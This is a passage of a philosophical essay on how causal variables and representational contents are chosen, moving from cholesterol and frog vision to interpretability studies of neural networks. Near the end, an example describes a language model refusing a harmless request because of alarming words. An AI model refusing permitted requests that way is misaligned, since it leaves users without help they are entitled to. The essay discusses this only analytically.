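The independence criterion excludes some combinations of variables. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the example of a model in which an object's coarse colour causes its exact shade. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while it stays scarlet, so we can't separate the supposed cause from its effect. A, B and C can't all be separate causes in one model either, because any two of them fix the third. The criterion also excludes combining *fly* with *undetached fly part*, since no experiment could present a frog with one and not the other. It allows *fly* and *small dark moving thing*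 together, because a frog can be shown a dark moving pellet that isn't a fly, or a fly that isn't dark.

### Total cholesterol

A variable can also fail because there are several ways to change it. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers find that high cholesterol seems to cause heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

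Suppose that each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a person's risk and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. A diet raises the total by 10 units without lowering either kind. If x of the 10 units are LDL, the risk changes by

2x − (10 − x) = 3x − 10

The change is −10 if all the extra cholesterol is HDL, +20 if it is all LDL, and anything in between if it is a mix, so "the effect of raising total cholesterol by 10" is ill defined.

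In Spirtes and Scheines's figures, people with the same medium total cholesterol have an 80% chance of heart disease if their LDL is high and their HDL is low, and a 10% chance if their LDL is low and their HDL is high. A randomised trial would measure the effect of one drug or diet, but we could not tell from the result that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect.

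Adding two quantities together is sometimes legitimate. If LDL and HDL each added 2 points of disease risk per unit, raising their total by 10 would add 20 points however the increase was split between them. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect *determinate*. The effect of the total might be determinate for heart disease but not for a disease that depends on HDL alone. Dong concludes that whether an intervention is well defined depends on which effect we are interested in. A realist can accept this relativity, because our interests select the disease but don't affect whether it depends only on the total.

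Someone who likes total cholesterol could also keep it and add a second variable, LDL minus HDL. Together, the two contain all the information about LDL and HDL. Raising the total by 10 while holding the difference fixed means adding 5 units of each, which raises the risk by 5 points. If the second variable were HDL and we held that fixed instead, the same rise in the total would add 20 points, and if it were LDL, the rise would subtract 10. Each pair gives a definite answer, so the example rules out using the total alone but not using it with a second variable.

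### One system in two vocabularies

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives an example in which interventions cannot tell us which complete set of variables is the right one. Two particles lie on a line at positions P₁ and P₂, and neither affects the other. We could describe them instead by Q₁ = 2P₁ + P₂ and Q₂ = P₁ + 2P₂. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then Q₁ is 7 and Q₂ is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes one of the P's but both of the Q's, which become 3 and 6. Lowering Q₁ from 7 to 4 while Q₂ stays at 8 changes one of the Q's but both of the P's, since the particles have to move to 0 and 4. By this test, the Q's are no more artificial than the P's. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error.

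The causal Markov condition seems to favour the P's. If P₁ and P₂ are independent and vary equally, Q₁ and Q₂ have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. But Spirtes points out that infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the condition if the variables are normally distributed and the system is linear. In the toy example, A and C are as independent as A and B when the four conditions come up equally often.

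Spirtes also discusses the toy example's three variables. If we describe the system by A and C, changing either one while holding the other fixed requires changing B. If we describe it by B and C, changing C while holding B fixed requires changing A. The instruction "change C" is therefore ambiguous, like "raise total cholesterol", until we say what should stay the same.

A staircase lamp has the same structure. Let A be the position of the switch at the bottom of the stairs and B the position of the switch at the top. C is 1 when their positions differ, which is exactly when the lamp is lit. The table shows which variables change in each vocabulary when someone flips the switches.

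| Action | Using A and B | Using B and C | Using A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick the bottom switch | A alone | C alone | both |
| Flick the top switch | B alone | both | C alone |
| Flick both at once | both | B alone | A alone |

For every pair of variables, two actions each change one variable and a third changes both, so the ability to intervene gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

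The actual house does give a reason to prefer A and B. It has a handle for A and a handle for B, but no single handle that moves both switches. A and B are therefore the only pair of variables for which each handle changes just one. If an electrician replaced the top switch's handle with a bar that flicked both switches, B and C would become the better pair by this test. Someone wanted the switches where they are, but the house has the same handles whatever a visitor wants to explain.

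Spirtes makes a similar point about the particles. Because they are in different places, changing Q₁ without disturbing Q₂ would require two coordinated movements at the same moment, and no mechanism could reliably produce these without a signal faster than light. But Spirtes doubts that this argument shows much outside such cases. A change counts as an intervention even if it happens by accident, and properties such as IQ and personality don't occupy separate regions of space. Neurons do have separate locations, so the argument may give us a reason to treat the firing rates of cells 1 and 2 as separate variables, though it gives less support for separating the colour and motion of the same field of dots.

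What the wiring responds to can also give us a reason to prefer some variables, though not always the same ones. The switches gave us a reason to use A and B. But if we pair C with either of them, whether the lamp is lit depends only on C, while if we use A and B, it depends on both. This is a reason to use C, and the lamp is the better guide to content because it corresponds to a readout. In the animal that turns left when cell 2 fires fast, the turn depends on A alone, whether we pair A with B or with C.

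### Which actions count as interventions

These tests assume that we know which action counts as a change to which variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how this assumption can fail in a dialogue between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Sofia is sure that one quantity, X, causes another, Y, so she predicts that setting Y to 5 will leave X unchanged. Omar makes Y equal to 5, but X changes too. Sofia says that Omar must have intervened on X as well, and asks him to try again. She accepts his next attempt, in which X stays the same. But if she rejects every attempt that conflicts with her prediction, no experiment could show that she is wrong.

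Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no rule for matching actions to interventions can combine several desirable properties without being circular in this way. They describe five rules that avoid the circularity by giving up at least one of those properties. They suggest that experiments can refute a causal model only given assumptions, often unstated, about which actions count as interventions.

Researchers can choose those assumptions before they see the results, and the results can then prove them wrong. This is true even if, as a defender of step (2) could say, the assumptions are one more choice. We can identify a flick of the bottom switch by where someone puts a finger, without deciding whether the flick changes A or C. Everyone will then agree on what the lamp does, whichever variables they use.

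*Natural Latents* (2025) examines, without starting from interventions, when agents with different concepts can be sure of translating each other's words. A *natural latent* is a variable that accounts for the connection between several parts of the world and that we can work out from each part separately. For example, someone who hears the roof and someone who sees the window can both tell that it is raining, and once we know it is raining, we may learn nothing more about the window from the noise. "Raining on an even date or dry on an odd one" is not a natural latent, because nobody can work it out from the noise alone. Agents who use words for natural latents over the same parts of the world can in principle translate them. This explains why quite different creatures might have a concept of rain, but what counts as a natural latent depends on how we divide the world into parts. The approach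 also gives us no way to choose between A and C in the toy example when they are independent, because there is then no connection between them to account for.

### How broad should a variable be?

Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism doesn't choose the right level of description either. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet. Woodward explains this by *proportionality*, roughly the requirement that different values of the cause should go with different values of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this requirement. But so does a variable whose only two values are scarlet and cyan, since changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. Interventionism, as Woodward formulated it, allows anything with at least two values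 to be a variable.

We could exclude "scarlet or cyan" by requiring the variable to cover every way of producing the effect. But the pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The best explanation would then be that it saw red or got food or felt a tickle or received a current, which tells us very little about why it pecked.

Woodward also values *stability*, which means that a causal relationship holds under many background conditions. The long list is less stable because seeing red requires light and smelling food requires moving air. Franklin-Hall replies that we can write each item's conditions into the variable, as in "red in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting variable is proportional, covers every case and depends on no further conditions. Interventionists therefore need some other limit on variables. They could appeal to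 Lewis's natural properties or, in a proposal Franklin-Hall credits to John Campbell, prefer variables that we can currently manipulate.

The frog's fibres raise the same problem. If their content included everything that makes them fire, even a current from an electrode, they could never fire by mistake. Shea's appeal to success avoids this result but doesn't decide between broader and narrower contents, such as *fly* and *non-poisonous fly*. Campbell's proposal would be an odd way to choose between them, since what biologists can manipulate has no obvious bearing on what a frog represents.

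### What is left of step (2)

The variable "matched" now seems less of a problem. Painting a fly changes its colour but not its food value. To change its colour without changing whether it is matched, we would have to paint it and also remove its nutrients. Because these are separate processes, we have a reason to prefer colour and food value as variables, and this reason doesn't depend on anyone's interest in frogs.

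Someone who insists on "matched" still has to agree that a dark pellet doesn't feed a frog, because the pellet is unmatched and dark unmatched objects don't feed frogs. If the signal's content is that something nutritious is present, this person can state it as "dark and matched, or pale and unmatched", and the same firings will be mistakes. So step (2) may be true of the choice between two equally good complete vocabularies, but that doesn't make the correctness condition depend on the analyst.

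Step (2) is more troublesome when the candidates differ in breadth. *Fly* and *flying nutritious object* aren't equivalent in any vocabulary, because the dangled scrap of meat is a flying nutritious object but not a fly. Interventions can show that food value matters, but not which of the broader or narrower conditions that include it is the content. Unless natural properties or some other objective limit can settle which one it is, a realist has to accept step (2) for this smaller group of candidates. If Shea is right that success fixes content, the firing at the pellet is still a mistake on all of them.

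## Labels for features in artificial neural networks

Realists hold that history and use fix what a cell represents, but biologists can rarely observe either in full. There is no record of what ancestral frogs ate, and an electrode detects only a few of the cells that respond to a burst. Researchers who study artificial networks have far better access. They can read every *activation*, the number that corresponds to a firing rate, and they can change any activation and run the same input again. They also know the *training objective*, the formula that scores a network's outputs while a training program adjusts its connections. If labels for neurons depended on the analyst only because so much of the brain is hidden, labels for network features shouldn't depend on the analyst.

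### One neuron, three labels

The label that seems to fit a neuron can depend on the text used to examine it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in an early study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed sentences to BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked for those that activated a chosen neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

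The team tested how common this was using 624,712 sentences from four collections and 25 randomly chosen neurons. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without being told whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random ones. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the space of activations, which mix all the neurons together, showed patterns as often as single neurons did.

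The team traced this mainly to the collections of sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where nearby sentences tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences furthest along any direction will therefore probably share something, but what they share will depend on the collection. Similarly, the northernmost villages of Italy are German-speaking and those of Finland are largely Sámi, but being far north has no particular connection with either language.

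Neuron 221 had the same activation for a given sentence whichever collection the researchers were studying. The three labels conflict only if each is supposed to hold for English sentences in general, and testing them on the other collections shows that they don't. Anyone who studies only one collection is missing evidence, much as Hartline was when he tested the frog's fibres only with spots of light. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some patterns that held in all four collections. For almost 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, as the activation rose.

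Many researchers have since turned from neurons to *sparse autoencoders*. These programs learn a long list of directions, only a few of which are needed at a time to reconstruct the network's activity. The directions are often easier to label than neurons, but they aren't unique. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that separately trained autoencoders may find different features, although the subspaces these features occupy are reproducible. For example, one autoencoder might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs span the same plane, so choosing between them is a choice of coordinates.

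Researchers also choose how long the list of features is. With a longer list, a single feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that networks have one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They also note that "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input, which is the difference between vehicle and content. Their comparison with biology works well for vehicles but is less reassuring for content, because whether an activation was a mistake can depend on how broad the label is. A response to the dangled meat is a mistake if the label is *fly*, but not if it is *flying nutritious object*.

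### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers can ask which algorithm a network carries out instead of labelling its features one at a time. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to output "true" if the items match within both pairs or within neither, and "false" otherwise. One algorithm first works out P, whether the first two items match, and Q, whether the last two match, and then checks whether P and Q have the same truth value.

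To test whether the network works this way, researchers propose an *alignment map*, which assigns one part of the network's internal activity to P and another to Q. They run the network on an input for which P is true, then copy the activity assigned to P into a run on an input for which P is false. If the network uses P as the algorithm does, its answer should flip. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test is more demanding than checking for a correlation, because the network's own later layers produce the answer.

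Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Any network then passes for any algorithm that does the same task, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can;
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some pattern of activity that would produce it;
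- the network has enough neurons in a suitable order to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the second assumption lets the map recover the input from the activity, and so compute the value P should have. The third ensures that after a swap there is always some activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the map can put the network into that state. The map does the calculation, and the network only has to output the result. Putnam's list of states for the rock was similar, but it left out what would have happened in other circumstances, whereas this map also gives the right results for the altered runs.

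The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to find maps by training them. For the task with two pairs, they used a small three-layer network. When they allowed only linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. With a flexible map, which was itself a neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. In untrained networks, whose connections were still random, the flexible map reached over 80% accuracy.

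They got a more striking result with Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other. In untrained models of every size, the flexible map reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. The largest model, with 410 million adjustable numbers, only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their accuracy on the swaps was lower after training than before it. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

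This shows that the method lacks constraints, not that there is no fact about what the models do. An untrained model can't identify who received the coin, so a test that finds the algorithm in it has given a false positive. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names they hadn't used to train it, accuracy was low, so the map had apparently memorised facts about particular names. Linear maps also followed the largest model's actual progress much more closely.

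Sutter and colleagues prefer linear maps for this reason but say they can't justify the preference formally and know of no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. The earlier discussion of readouts suggests a partial justification. Each layer of these networks begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a linear map finds what the next layer can use in one step. But several layers together can use information in more complicated ways, so a rule that allows only linear maps would miss some of the information they use.

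### Many explanations of one small network

More than one candidate can pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when the inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to test every *circuit*, meaning any part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that still computed the function perfectly.

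For each circuit, the team then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Each reading had to be consistent, meaning that its gates always gave the values it assigned to the activations. The team found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. This is an undercount because they left out readings that only swap 0 and 1, or that spread a gate over several neurons.

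They also started with an algorithm and looked for its place in the network. Exclusive or can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the team counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute it. They tested just two algorithms. Both could be located in the network so that every swap gave the predicted answer, in 159 ways in total.

As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The problem also arose outside logic gates, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed this task.

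Many of these explanations can be true together, although Méloux and colleagues call them incompatible because they propose different algorithms, or different places for the same one. If either of two cables could hold up a bridge, an engineer who says the left cable is enough and another who says the right one is enough are both correct. The circuit test shows what is enough when everything else is removed, but not how the intact network divides the computation among its parts.

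Many descriptions of a neuron as a logic gate can also be true together. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of its two binary inputs that are 1. Like Shagrir's three-level device, it computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 are grouped together, and AND if 0 and 1 are. Both descriptions are true. If the next layer responds differently to each of the three values, the most informative description is that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1.

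The team knew every connection and every activation in this network, so no causal fact about it is missing. They lack a rule for when a simplified description counts as *the* explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest description still left more than one candidate. They suggest that an explanation should also have to justify whatever it leaves out, which seems a good rule for the circuits. They also consider the pragmatic answer that several explanations are acceptable if they all help to predict and control the network.

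The result shows little about content, because the inputs are zeros and ones that don't stand for anything, and all the readings agree about when the output is correct. They differ only over the neurons between input and output. Knowing the training objective is of limited help with these middle neurons, because the objective scores only the output. Training changed a middle neuron's connections when this improved the score, but no part of the score depended on whether that neuron was on for the right inputs. A realist who thinks a middle neuron can make a mistake has to work out what counts as a mistake from the neuron's contribution to the output, as Shea does for the parts of the machine that finds its charger.

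### Reading classes from connections

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* describes an experiment that tests how much a network's connections reveal without an analyst's map. The experiment used networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron has 50 incoming connections. The researchers measured how similar these connections were for every pair of output neurons, recorded the results in a table and shuffled the order of the neurons. They then tried to work out from the table which neuron stood for which digit.

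One method compared the table with an average of the tables from five networks whose neuron order was known. It tried all 3,628,800 orders of the ten neurons and chose the one that brought the two tables closest. For networks trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, this identified every output neuron correctly. For networks trained in the standard way, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although both kinds classified digits about equally well.

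The other method was to train a second neural network as a decoder. It was given tables from 800 networks along with the correct answers, and then had to identify neurons in networks it hadn't seen. It was right 75% of the time with dropout and 25% without. The perfect score came from direct comparison, but both methods needed networks with known labels.

One objection is that such a method is just another outside interpreter. The paper replies that a file format is an arbitrary convention, whereas these methods discover structure that is already in the networks and recurs in networks with different hidden layers. That is true, and any analyst who computes the table will get the same numbers. But the table only shows which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in another. The label "7" comes from the five reference networks, which have it because people labelled the training images.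 Someone with no reference networks might notice that two neurons are unusually similar, but could not tell from this that either had anything to do with digits.

The relations would be the same even if the network were about something else. Suppose a second team trains an identical network on readings from a pressure pad on which people press raised plastic numerals, and the readings happen to be the same numbers as the pixels in the images. Training could then produce exactly the same connections, and therefore the same table of similarities, although one network would classify marks in ink and the other raised shapes. The paper acknowledges that it measures ambiguity within a context, which includes the kind of data. It suggests that a better decoder could infer the context too, since one decoder distinguished networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing 99.8%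 of the time. But that decoder also learned from labelled examples, and it couldn't separate two datasets that consisted of the same numbers.

Mallory holds in *Representation in LLMs* that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if the system has operations that exploit it. The digit classifier never compares the connections of its output neurons with one another; only the researcher's program does. On Mallory's view, then, the similarities between those connections don't represent anything for the network.

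### Does training give a network task functions?

Shea's account offers a way to connect a network to the world, because a task function depends on what happened when the system succeeded. The digit classifier gives the right answer for many different images, and learning stabilised this, because the training program kept changing the connections in ways that improved the answers. That seems enough for a task function. People chose the objective, but their choice then became part of the system's causal history, as it did with the monkeys that learned to judge dots.

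It is less clear which content the training history selects. Suppose the labellers marked some badly written sevens as ones, and the network learned to output "one" for them. These outputs were scored as correct in training, but by ordinary standards the network misclassified the digits. The output neuron might represent *one*, or *shape that the labellers called a one*. Shea requires that a correlation explain success without mediation, which seems to favour the second content, because the digit affected the score only through the label. A defender of *one* could reply that a causal explanation should capture the general pattern, in which labels match digits, and that people kept using the network because it identifies digits. Egan would presumably put the training history in her theory proper and leave both contents to the gloss.

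The same issue arises on a larger scale for language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of these models can be about the world, independently of how people interpret them, and that a model needs neither a body nor senses for this. In their view, a state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have gained the function of carrying that information through a history of selection. A state that helps a model answer questions about Paris could meet the first condition because the city affected what people wrote and their writing affected the model. It could meet the second if training preserved the state because it carried that information.

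The second condition is harder to meet. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word of a text, and the fact that "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together might explain its success without any mention of the city. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises a related problem for theories that base content on shared structure. Even if a model's states mirror the layout of French cities, the model has to exploit that correspondence in a way that explains its success, and a system that handles only text may not have the right kind of tasks for this.

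This objection is weaker for models that do more than predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models are increasingly multimodal and built into systems that use tools. If training rewards a model for booking a seat on a train, the model succeeds only if the train exists, and writing a sentence about one is not enough. Whether a state has content about the world then depends on what that model's training rewarded, which its developers can at least look up.

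Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection between a representation and its object is what matters, but thinks they haven't explained how language models get that connection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet important conditions of informational, causal, structural and function-based theories of representation. Even if they are right, these theories may assign different contents to the same state. Neander and Shea, for example, both think the frog's fibres represent something, but disagree about what they represent when the frog sees a pellet.

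Mallory adds that a language model has several kinds of vehicle, including directions in the space of activations and distances between activations. An *attention head*, a component that controls how much the processing of one word draws on another, computes how well two activations match by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results. One direction in the activation for "she" might therefore carry the information that the word is singular, while its match with the activation for "Ana" carries the information that they refer to the same person. Two researchers who label these differently needn't disagree, because they are labelling different vehicles. Mallory also separates what a network stores in its connections from what its passing activations represent. These distinctions mean that a network has more contents, but they don't make any of those contents indeterminate.

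According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster think the AI concept of representation differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science with regard to content, use and the ability to misrepresent. This fits Williams and colleagues' observation that engineers sometimes call any pattern of activity in a middle layer a representation, whether or not it has the job of encoding anything. A representation in that sense has no correctness condition, so it is meaningless to ask which of two labels gives its real content. Network states could still be representations in the stricter sense as well, depending on their training and use.

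### What changing a feature adds

Researchers often have a language model label features. It reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, which scores well if it predicts the feature's activation on new passages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class this as evidence of correlation, and report that such descriptions can score well even on random structure. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If the activity in some layer predicts when the model will refuse, an analyst could decode refusal from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer makes the model refuse, because an earlier layer might affect both the layer's activity and the refusal.

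If researchers change only a feature's activity and the model refuses more often, that activity affects refusal under the conditions they tested. This result rules out labels for information that is present but unused. It doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism, or that it will work the same way on new kinds of request. Hu and colleagues add that researchers can know that a component affects an outcome without knowing what it contributes. When researchers switch off an attention head, for example, later parts of the network may partly compensate, so the change in the output reflects both the missing head and the compensation.

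Interventions can also create effects that don't occur in normal use. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activity along a chosen direction can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but nothing in the network uses it. Unit 2 would affect the output if it were active, but it is 0 for every input. The network's state is (1, 0) for plurals and (0, 0) for singulars. If we copy the part of the plural state that lies along the diagonal (1, 1) into the singular run, we get (0.5, 0.5). Unit 2 is now active, so the output changes and the diagonal appears to represent grammatical number.

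Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the warning defines illusions too broadly, so that some intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions. They blame the illusions found in practice on how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its interventions. In the two-unit example, checking that unit 2 stays at 0 in ordinary runs easily reveals the mistake, but a neuroscientist could seldom check every cell this way.

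Even with better access to the network, however, intervening on a feature can't always determine its content. Suppose a model refuses more when researchers strengthen a certain direction and less when they weaken it. The direction might represent that *the request is harmful* or that *the request contains alarming words*. When someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, the direction becomes active and the model refuses. The activation is a mistake if the content is *harmful*, but accurate if it is *alarming words*. Strengthening or weakening the direction again won't help to decide between them, because this changes the activation without changing the request, and the effect on refusal would be the same under either label.

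Researchers can also vary the requests, and they might find that the direction correlates more closely with alarming words than with harm. Neander would treat that as a reason to choose *alarming words*. Shea would ask what made refusals successful in training. If human raters gave low scores to refusals of harmless requests that contained alarming words, then alarming words alone didn't make a refusal successful, which supports *harmful*. If a program assigned the scores by searching for such words, the training history would support *alarming words*. Biologists have to reconstruct this kind of history for the frog, but a developer may have a record of every score.

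The record might still not distinguish *harmful* from *harmful in the opinion of the raters*. If the raters were right about every training example, the same examples met both conditions. If the raters made mistakes, the model got its scores by agreeing with the raters, as the digit classifier did with the badly written sevens.
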